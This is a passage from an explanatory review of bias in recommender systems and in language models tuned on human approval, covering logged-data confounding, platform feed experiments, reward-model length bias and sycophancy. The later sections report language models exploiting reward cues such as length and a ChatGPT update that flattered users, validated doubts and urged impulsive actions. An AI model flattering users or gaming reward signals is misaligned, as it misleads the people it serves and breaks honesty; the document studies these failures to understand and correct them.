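where the sum covers the values of x₂. For travel, this is half of 20% plus half of 1%. A team can therefore remove a feature from the live system, but must still use it in training while the log comes from a system that relied on it. Inverse propensity weighting works as well, since the system knows the probability of each choice it made.

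Waiting a day fixes the problem only if the old policy stops running. Companies often run A/B tests, which compare two versions by sending some users to each. If version A uses only x₁, version B uses x₁ and x₂, and both train on the combined log, A remains confounded for as long as the test runs, and the comparison exaggerates the value of x₂. Training each version on its own log avoids this but leaves each with less data. A similar problem arises when one team predicts clicks, another predicts sales after a click, and they use different features.

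Merkov and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations with two features of five values each and ten possible recommendations. The mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers, but they do affect how many clicks a real system loses. They call the problem "pervasive" based on their knowledge of industry practice, since the simulations don't measure how common it is.

### Simulated feedback loops

Each new log depends on what an earlier model recommended, so errors can build up. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this with 100 users and ten new items in each round. Every user had fixed tastes, knew nearly all of an item's value to them before choosing it, and chose one item per round. Users multiplied each item's expected value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's rank in the recommendations,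 and chose the item with the highest result. An item at rank 5 therefore needed about 3.6 times the expected value of the item at rank 1 to be chosen over it.

The researchers compared four common types of recommender, based on overall popularity, item attributes, friends' choices, or patterns of choices across users, with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew everyone's tastes. To measure how similar users became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two people with 50 items each and 20 in common would score 20/80, or 0.25.

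When a recommender was trained only once, users briefly became a little more alike than under the ideal system, and then the effect faded. When it was retrained after every round, users became increasingly alike but didn't value their choices correspondingly more. The users who got the least value were generally the ones most similar to their partners. Recommenders that made users about equally alike could still differ in how unevenly they spread attention across items.

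*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software tool for such simulations, partially checks the study by reconstructing it from its published description, with 400 runs per recommender instead of ten. The results were qualitatively similar, though not identical. The description did not specify some details that affected the results, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance. The researchers tried many versions and kept the one whose results were closest to the original. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the design in advance.

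They then let producers respond to what users chose. Each producer gradually made a narrower range of items, even when the recommendations were random. This narrowing isn't necessarily bad, since a producer may be learning what its audience likes. If two producers slowly become alike, their separate audiences will consume more similar material, but a measure of similarity that counts shared items will not detect it.

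These simulations show that repeated training can make people's choices more alike even if their tastes never change. They can't show whether real recommenders change people's tastes, because Chaney and colleagues fixed the tastes in advance. They also can't show how large the effect is on a real platform, where people can search for something else or leave. The researchers designed the rule for how rank affects choice to resemble observed clicks, but they chose other parts of the model, such as the single choice per round, for convenience. Measuring the effect on real people requires changing what some of them see and comparing them with others.

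The feedback loop also affects tests. Chaney and colleagues point out that testing on held-back data from a log favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. The website behind MovieLens recommends films using patterns in users' past ratings, so methods of that type will probably look better on its data than they are. Same-distribution tests usually have this weakness, but here the old recommender also helped create the distribution.

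### People who click on anything

Randomising what people see removes exposure bias, but a model can still learn a shortcut. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaker*, found one at Meituan, a Chinese services platform, where a model chooses which of about 20 promotions to show each user in a single slot on the payment page. To collect training data, the researchers assigned promotions to users at random for three weeks.

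The shortcut was each user's general tendency to click. Suppose Ann accepts 4.2% of cashback offers and 3.8% of card offers, and Bob accepts 0.1% and 0.3%. A model that predicts 4% for Ann and 0.2% for Bob, whatever the offer, will be almost as accurate as a perfect one, but useless for choosing an offer because it gives both offers the same score. Standard training rewards the model mostly for distinguishing Ann from Bob, even though the system only has to choose which offer to show each of them.

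Meituan's existing model showed signs of relying on a shortcut. Its most important promotion feature ranked seventh overall, and its most important user feature was six times as important as that one. Adding all the promotion features reduced the prediction loss by only 0.00005. The small reduction doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because people's preferences among the promotions might be weak.

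Breaker sorts users into four groups with similar characteristics while it learns to predict responses. Each group has its own small network, and the prediction is

ŷ = Σ q_k ŷ_k,

where ŷ_k is the prediction of network k and q_k is the probability that the user belongs to group k. Users within a group have similar tendencies to click, so each network has to explain more of the remaining differences by the match between user and promotion.

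In tests on held-back data, Wang and colleagues counted how often a model's first choice was the promotion the user had responded to. Breaker scored 6.4% on one page and 9.5% on another, compared with 6.0% and 8.9% for the best of the other models. These scores are low partly because each user had seen only one promotion, chosen at random. Picking at random from 20 promotions would score 5%, so the company's older type of model was no better than guessing on the first page, where it scored 5.04%. Responses were also very rare. On the second page, Breaker's lead came from fewer than ten of roughly 1,000 responses in the test set.

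Without the grouping task, the same network scored 5.3% and 8.0%, which suggests that the grouping task mattered more than the extra networks. During training, the model became worse at ranking users for most promotions but better at choosing promotions for users, as one would expect if it was relying less on the shortcut.

The live test is better evidence of practical value. Over seven days in March 2023, Breaker raised conversions (completed responses such as signing up for a service) by 4.93% on one page and 7.15% on the other. Both gains were statistically significant, but each page used a different comparison model, and neither was Breaker without the grouping. The test therefore shows that Breaker outperformed those models, but it is less direct evidence that removing the shortcut was the reason. Meituan has since deployed Breaker to tens of millions of users a day.

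### A penalty for information about the user

Most companies train recommenders on ordinary logs, where the old recommender can also turn irrelevant item features into cues. If a music service has mostly shown tracks with a certain tag to its keenest listeners, the tag will predict plays even if nobody cares about it. The cue stops working when the model scores tracks that the old system would not have shown those listeners. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026), Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues at Spotify and elsewhere try to remove such cues without randomised data. They train the model's representation of each item to predict the outcome, but penalise it for containing information about the user. The model still gets the user's features separately, so it can personalise recommendations.

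The experiment used real features of users and videos, with simulated clicks and a planted cue. The cue was linked to the user in training but random in the shifted test. The table shows the AUC for each training method.

| Training method | Same-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Weighted by exact propensities | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Penalty for information about the user | 0.722 | 0.721 |
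| Cue replaced with random values | 0.724 | 0.724 |

Weighting made the model robust but less accurate, even though the researchers supplied the true probabilities, because a few examples had very large weights. The penalty kept most of the accuracy. A rival method designed to separate people's interests from their tendency to follow the crowd scored 0.691 on the shifted test, no better than ordinary training, because the planted cue was unrelated to popularity.

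In a live test with millions of Spotify users, the version with the penalty raised track streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. The two versions had performed about equally well on logged data, so that data alone would have given no reason to switch. The theory assumes that the log records every relevant confounder, which Felekis and colleagues accept is almost certainly untrue at Spotify, so the live result supports the method more than the theory.

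### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend a film from a written description of someone's tastes, without any click log, so it might avoid some of these biases. But text has a popularity bias too, since people write far more about famous films than obscure ones. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) notes that researchers had hardly examined this question for ChatGPT.

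One way to measure popularity bias is to count how often each item appears in the training data, average this count over the items a recommender suggests to each user, and then average over users. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) uses this measure to check tests as well as recommenders. If the recommenders that suggest the most popular items also get the best test scores, the test may be biased toward popular items. Test data usually lack judgements for most pairs of users and items, and the study examines whether filling these gaps with a language model's judgements can weaken the link between popularity and test scores.

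*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) tests for popularity bias by comparing the items in a model's right and wrong answers. For example, if niche items made up 60% of the wrong answers but only 30% of the right ones, the model would be worse at recommending them. The study concludes that language models have this bias, and warns that it could grow as popular items gain more exposure. However, *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which recommenders based on language models were less biased than traditional ones, and careful prompting reduced the bias further. Both findings can be true, because language models could have less of the bias than older systems and still have some. A company that fine-tunes a language model on its own click log may reintroduce the log's biases.

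Position can affect a language model's recommendations before any user sees them. Developers often give the model a list of candidates to rank, and the model may favour items because of their place in that list. Multiple-choice questions pose a similar problem. In Young's tests, changing only the order of the options changed a few answers. Order could matter more in recommendation, because several films may suit a person equally well, while a quiz question has a correct answer. Developers can measure the effect by shuffling the candidates and ranking them again. Averaging the ranks over several shuffles should reduce it, but each shuffle requires another run of the model.

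## Randomised experiments on recommender platforms

An ordinary click log contains little information about how people would have responded to a different recommender, but A/B tests and other randomised trials can measure this. These trials provide evidence on whether better prediction makes recommenders rely more on popular items, and whether the behaviour recommenders learn to predict is a good guide to what users want.

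### Better prediction and popular titles

The largest published test of the first question comes from Netflix, where recommendations drive about 80% of viewing. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the version of the recommender from the start of the trial. The other got the live version, with every improvement Netflix released during the trial. Companies call this a holdback test because they hold the new versions back from one group.

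The updates changed the model's design, training and features, and the weight it gave to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. Some added specialised rankers for parts of the interface. None was designed to favour titles of a particular popularity.

The researchers sorted titles by number of plays into the top 5%, the bottom 50% and the 45% in between. The updated system recommended the top group less often, the middle group more often, and the bottom half about as often as before. Plays of the three groups shifted in the same way.

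The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares. If four titles have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the sum is 0.30. Moving five percentage points from the first title to the third lowers it to 0.285, a fall of 5%.

| Outcome | Change with the updated system |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
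| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Plays probably shifted less than recommendations because people also search for titles and continue series they have already started. The gains in viewing are small, but they come from two months of routine work. By an earlier estimate, going back to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days with a play by 4%, so the trial's 0.21% gain is about a twentieth of that.

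Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by treating popularity as a fallback. In their model, a title's value to a user is its general appeal plus that user's personal taste for it. The recommender knows the general appeal but gets only a noisy signal of the taste. Its score for title j is

s_j = μ_j + w_j η_j, where w_j = α_j σ² / (1 + α_j σ²).

Here μ_j is the general appeal, η_j is the signal, σ² measures how much tastes vary and α_j is the precision of the signal. When α_j is close to zero, so is the weight w_j, and the system ranks titles by general appeal alone. Better technology raises α_j for every title, but α_j also depends on how much data the system has on that title.

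Suppose σ² is 1, and a hit has a general appeal 1 point above that of a moderately popular film and 3 points above that of an obscure one. The signals say nothing special about this user and the hit, but equal 3 for each of the other two films. If α is 0.25 for the moderately popular film, the weight is 0.2 and the film gains 0.6 points, so the system still recommends the hit. If better technology raises α to 1, the film gains 1.5 points and wins. The obscure film has a quarter as much data, so its gain rises only from about 0.2 to 0.6, far short of the 3 points it needs. (Two months of updates would improve the signal much less than this.)

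The model also implies that the result depends on how good the recommender already is. Improving a crude system mostly helps people who like hits, while improving a nearly perfect one would mostly help obscure titles. This may be why some earlier studies of older algorithms found that recommenders concentrated consumption on popular items. The same could still happen on a new service with little data.

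All the researchers were Netflix employees. The trial compared two versions of a mature recommender, so it doesn't show what would happen without one. It also tested the updates together, and some of them changed which actions count as success, so part of the shift may come from a different goal rather than better prediction. Still, the trial is good evidence that improving a recommender doesn't have to make it rely more on popularity.

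The experiment is weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because it measured only what people did. Results on the measures closest to satisfaction were mixed. Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of their titles that met this viewing threshold fell slightly, as did the share that got a thumbs-up. Better recommendations may have led people to start extra titles that they liked a little less than their usual choices. The researchers tried to separate this effect from changes in the quality of the other titles, but could not tell whether that quality had risen or fallen.

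### Impulse and reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. It introduces the model by comparing the platform to a host who sees guests empty a bowl of crisps and might conclude that they want more, when some of them hope someone will take the bowl away. Anyone who uses implicit feedback as a design shortcut faces the same problem, even with the best intentions.

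In the model, each user has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the current item. System 2 is reflective, and its view of what is worthwhile counts as the user's real interest. Someone looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
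- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. The researchers call this moreishness.

A visit lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items on average. The first term is the time that system 2 enjoys, and the second is the time the user stays on after system 2 has had enough. The net benefit to the user is

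(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If this is negative, system 2 decides not to visit at all. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows lengthen visits from 10 items to 14, but one raises the benefit to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until the benefit reaches zero and the user suddenly quits, as in the familiar case of a heavy user who deletes an account.

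Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the benefit grows from 5 to 6 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the benefit only until p reaches 0.5.

The formulas show that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. They also depend on treating the user's reflective judgement as the one that counts, which people may dispute. Someone who plans to read the news but watches and enjoys cat videos instead is not obviously worse off. Measuring the gap between engagement and reflective judgement requires asking users.

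### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

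Participants rated tweets from the engagement-based ranking slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets from the ranking made participants feel worse about the other political side than the most recent tweets did.

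Twitter's own trials had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Together, the results suggest that engagement is a passable guide to what people want in general but a poor one for politics. However, a gain of 0.06 over a list sorted by time is small for a large personalised system.

Each person judged tweets from both sources once, in a survey, and was not randomly assigned to use either feed, so the study can't show how either feed would affect anyone over time. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

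Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. People's considered answers can therefore favour a one-sided feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell without the feed becoming more one-sided. They could not test whether people would have welcomed more civil tweets from the other side, because they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement.

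### Changing people's feeds

Trials that change people's feeds for days or months can measure effects that a survey of single posts can't. The best-known were run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. Researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feed lowered engagement, but none of the changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

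For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. About a quarter of the users had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

Among those users, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on life satisfaction or on hostility between supporters of the two parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on views and reduced engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

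The researchers attribute the asymmetry partly to accounts that people started following because of the algorithm and kept following without it. The two groups had initially chosen different feeds, so they may also differ in how easily a feed influences them. But if the researchers' explanation is right, a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the accounts in it partly reflect the algorithm's earlier recommendations. That influence may also have reduced the differences that Milli and colleagues measured.

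More engagement without more life satisfaction is only weak evidence that the two can diverge, because even a much better feed might do little to change how satisfied people are with their lives.

Other researchers have changed the ranking without the platform's help, using browser extensions that reorder posts before people see them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. For one week, the extension moved high-scoring posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

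People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys within the feed, seeing fewer of the posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in a survey after the trial.

Engagement did not change significantly, so such a ranking might do a platform little harm, but the trial was too small to establish this. People reshared 0.46% of posts when shown fewer hostile posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and 1.07% when shown more hostile posts, compared with 0.52% in that control group. Differences of that size would matter to a platform if they were real.

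A larger trial found that engagement can rise or fall. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two of the alternatives ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher, and one of those also ranked posts with insults and outrage lower. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fifth added news from 95 sources.

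On average across the five, hostility between party supporters fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The trial found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

The increase on X is evidence that its ranking did not already maximise engagement, so a platform may be able to improve a feed without reducing the time people spend on it. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, though, so it is unclear whether people used X more overall.

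People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for the feeds that added news or posts challenging stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two alternatives that individually reduced hostility significantly. The other, which ranked constructive posts higher and outrage lower, had no significant effect on reported experience. Social benefit, user enjoyment and time on site are therefore separate outcomes, and a ranking that improves one may worsen another.

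The effect on hostility is small and only just significant, but Piccardi and colleagues found a similar one, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In both trials, only the participants' feeds changed, while everyone else posted as before. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, people who post for attention would have a reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect this adaptation to make the effect larger, but experiments that change only the participants' feeds cannot test that.

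### Clicks with a purpose

Some clicks are deliberate, although the two-system model contrasts partly impulsive behaviour with considered survey answers. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many clicked on posts to get more like them, or quickly skipped posts they disliked to get fewer. Users may also skip videos they would normally enjoy because their feed has become repetitive. A system that treats the skip as dislike would get the person's taste wrong, although it might still deliver the variety they wanted.

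*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had engaged with content or avoided it to influence what other people see. Some do this to promote creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. In the paper's mathematical model, such a campaign can improve recommendations for people with unusual tastes. It can also raise the platform's engagement figures, even though the participants mean it as a protest.

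Buttons that let people say what they want to see are less ambiguous than clicks, and sometimes contradict them. Meta introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook in 2022, and noted cases in which people liked a post and then asked to see less. Most people rarely use such controls, so platforms that want stated preferences have to ask users for them.

### Training on survey answers

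Facebook now does this for Reels, its short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the app asks people in randomly chosen sessions how well the video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Few people get the question each day, so a small model learns to predict the answers for everyone else. The ranking system then raises videos with high predicted scores and lowers those with low ones.

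The company's earlier rules guessed users' interests from their behaviour, and users agreed with only 48.3% of the videos the rules identified as matches. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%.

In a trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also says the system showed fewer generic recommendations based on popularity and more niche videos. This agrees with the Netflix result, though Meta's improvement came from a better target as well as better prediction.

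The trial shows that stated preference and engagement can improve together, as they do in part of Kleinberg and colleagues' model. It can't show that they usually do, because a company is unlikely to adopt or publicise a change that pleases users but reduces engagement. Better ratings are the least surprising of the results, since the system had learned to predict answers to that question. The small model uses the main system's predictions of behaviour as inputs, so it still infers most people's interests from what they and others do.

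The choice of question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large social media platform: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. The researchers, all at Meta, gave more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, which is the same idea as weighting clicks by propensity.

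Answers to the question about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "matches your interests". The paper's confidence intervals start above these values, at 0.71 and 0.66, so either the correlations or the intervals must be wrong. Either way, the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable, and a platform that trains on one will recommend somewhat different videos from one that trains on another.

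Bakhshi and colleagues preferred the question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. In live trials, a ranking system that used predicted answers to this question raised engagement and return visits, and showed people less low-quality content. Return visits are a better target than visit length if people decide to open an app through reflection, as the two-system model assumes, but a worse one if they open it out of habit, which the model leaves out.

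A company that chooses a survey question by how well it predicts return visits is again using behaviour as its standard. It could test such a system more independently by asking both groups, some weeks later, a question whose answers neither ranking had been trained to predict, such as whether they regretted the time they had spent.

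## Language models trained on human approval

Developers train language models partly on what people say about answers, much as Facebook ranks videos partly by what people say about them. Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing videos, a language model writes its own answers and can put a rewarded feature into every one. A cue that slightly influences people's judgements, such as length or a flattering tone, can therefore become far more common in the model's writing than in the answers people judged.

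### From comparisons to rewards

People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to give each answer y a score R(y) that fits these choices. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

exp(R(y₁)) / (exp(R(y₁)) + exp(R(y₂))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

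The developer then uses reinforcement learning to tune a language model so that its answers score highly. A penalty of strength β discourages it from moving too far from the reference model, which is usually the same model before this tuning. Under the best trade-off between score and penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model.

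If longer answers win 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and a reward model that fits the data adds log 1.5, or 0.405, to the score of a longer answer. If the reference model is equally likely to write a long or a short answer and β is 1, the tuned model writes the long one 60% of the time, as often as people preferred it. But developers often use a much smaller β. At 0.1, the odds of a long answer are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes the long one 98% of the time.

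Tuning amplifies good qualities in the same way. If people prefer correct answers to wrong ones 80% of the time, tuning raises the odds of a correct answer about a millionfold. A weak cue does the most harm where people can barely tell which answer is better. If the better of two equally long answers would win only 55% of the time, its quality adds 0.20 to its score. A worse but longer answer then scores 0.20 higher overall, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model writes it 89% of the time.

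### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference tuning came from longer answers. The researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, with β set to 0.04, on three sets of preferences: people's judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD).

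Reward scores rose in all three cases. To estimate how much of the gain came from features other than length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after tuning. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before tuning | Average length after tuning | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
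| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

WebGPT had the weakest preference for long answers, but almost all of its gain came from length, and only about 2.0% came from anything else. This is probably because its reward model had learned little besides length. The model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer one. The 2.0% is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after tuning had similar lengths. With β at 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain that didn't come from length was 15.1%.

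Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. On WebGPT, a panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the untuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for tuning with the reward model. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one percentage point better than the reward model.

The judges may themselves favour long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the untuned model, the WebGPT answers were longer than those from the length formula but won only 48% of the time. Tuning for length must have changed something else too, perhaps making the answers more descriptive. Length is therefore not a purely spurious cue, since a longer answer can be more informative.

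One remedy is to balance the data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between score and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the tuned model's answers averaged 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to answers from normal tuning 57% of the time.

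More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reduce the model's reliance on the cue, because the cue would predict the winner in those too. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) instead adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so training pushes the model to score them equally. A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally. Choosing the ties where the two scores differed most reduced reliance on the cue about as much as using a larger number of randomly chosen ties. Someone still has to know the cue to create the ties.

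### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants on four writing tasks. In existing preference data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and tuning a model to score higher with a reward model sometimes made its answers less truthful. The paper concludes that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy.

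In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later traced sycophancy through training by testing 13 saved versions of models from five families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the changes.

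However, human preferences may not explain all of this, because the further training also includes imitating example answers. Yao and colleagues found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, and earlier researchers had measured sycophancy in base models.

There may be more than two kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed types in 948 situations where a user put pressure on a model. A classifier that saw only the model's answers identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal representations separated the three types perfectly from layer 14 onward. A correction that suppresses one type might therefore leave the others intact. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways but don't test whether people perceive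 the answers as sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

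The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 less than a frank one on the main reward, but 0.6 more on thumbs-up ratings. Overall, the flattering answer scores 0.12 less if the ratings have 10% of the weight, and 0.04 more if they have 30%. At β = 0.1, and with a reference model equally likely to write either answer, this change in weight raises the share of flattering answers from 23% to 60%.

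OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do better on a test that counts those ratings. Recommender platforms have a similar gap between engagement and stated preference, although a thumbs-up is itself a stated preference. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

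This is OpenAI's own account, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new reward, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a reward model gives higher scores to long answers can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this may only replace one bias with another, because tuning still pushes the language model towards whatever else the reward model scores highly.

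They tuned a model with 3 billion parameters using a popular reward model and three sizes of length penalty, with four runs for each size. The table compares the results without a penalty and with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
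| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had worked. Tuning without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

One plausible mechanism is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them. Answers that sound confident also tend to score higher with reward models. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, because shorter answers may also have given the model less room to work things out. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be very different in other setups.

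Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether the true quality of the tuned model's answers rises and whether any unwanted feature other than the target changes.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

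Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers for it to score or rank. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on such a set can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the tuned model writes its own answers, which depend on the reference model, and the audit set doesn't describe that model.

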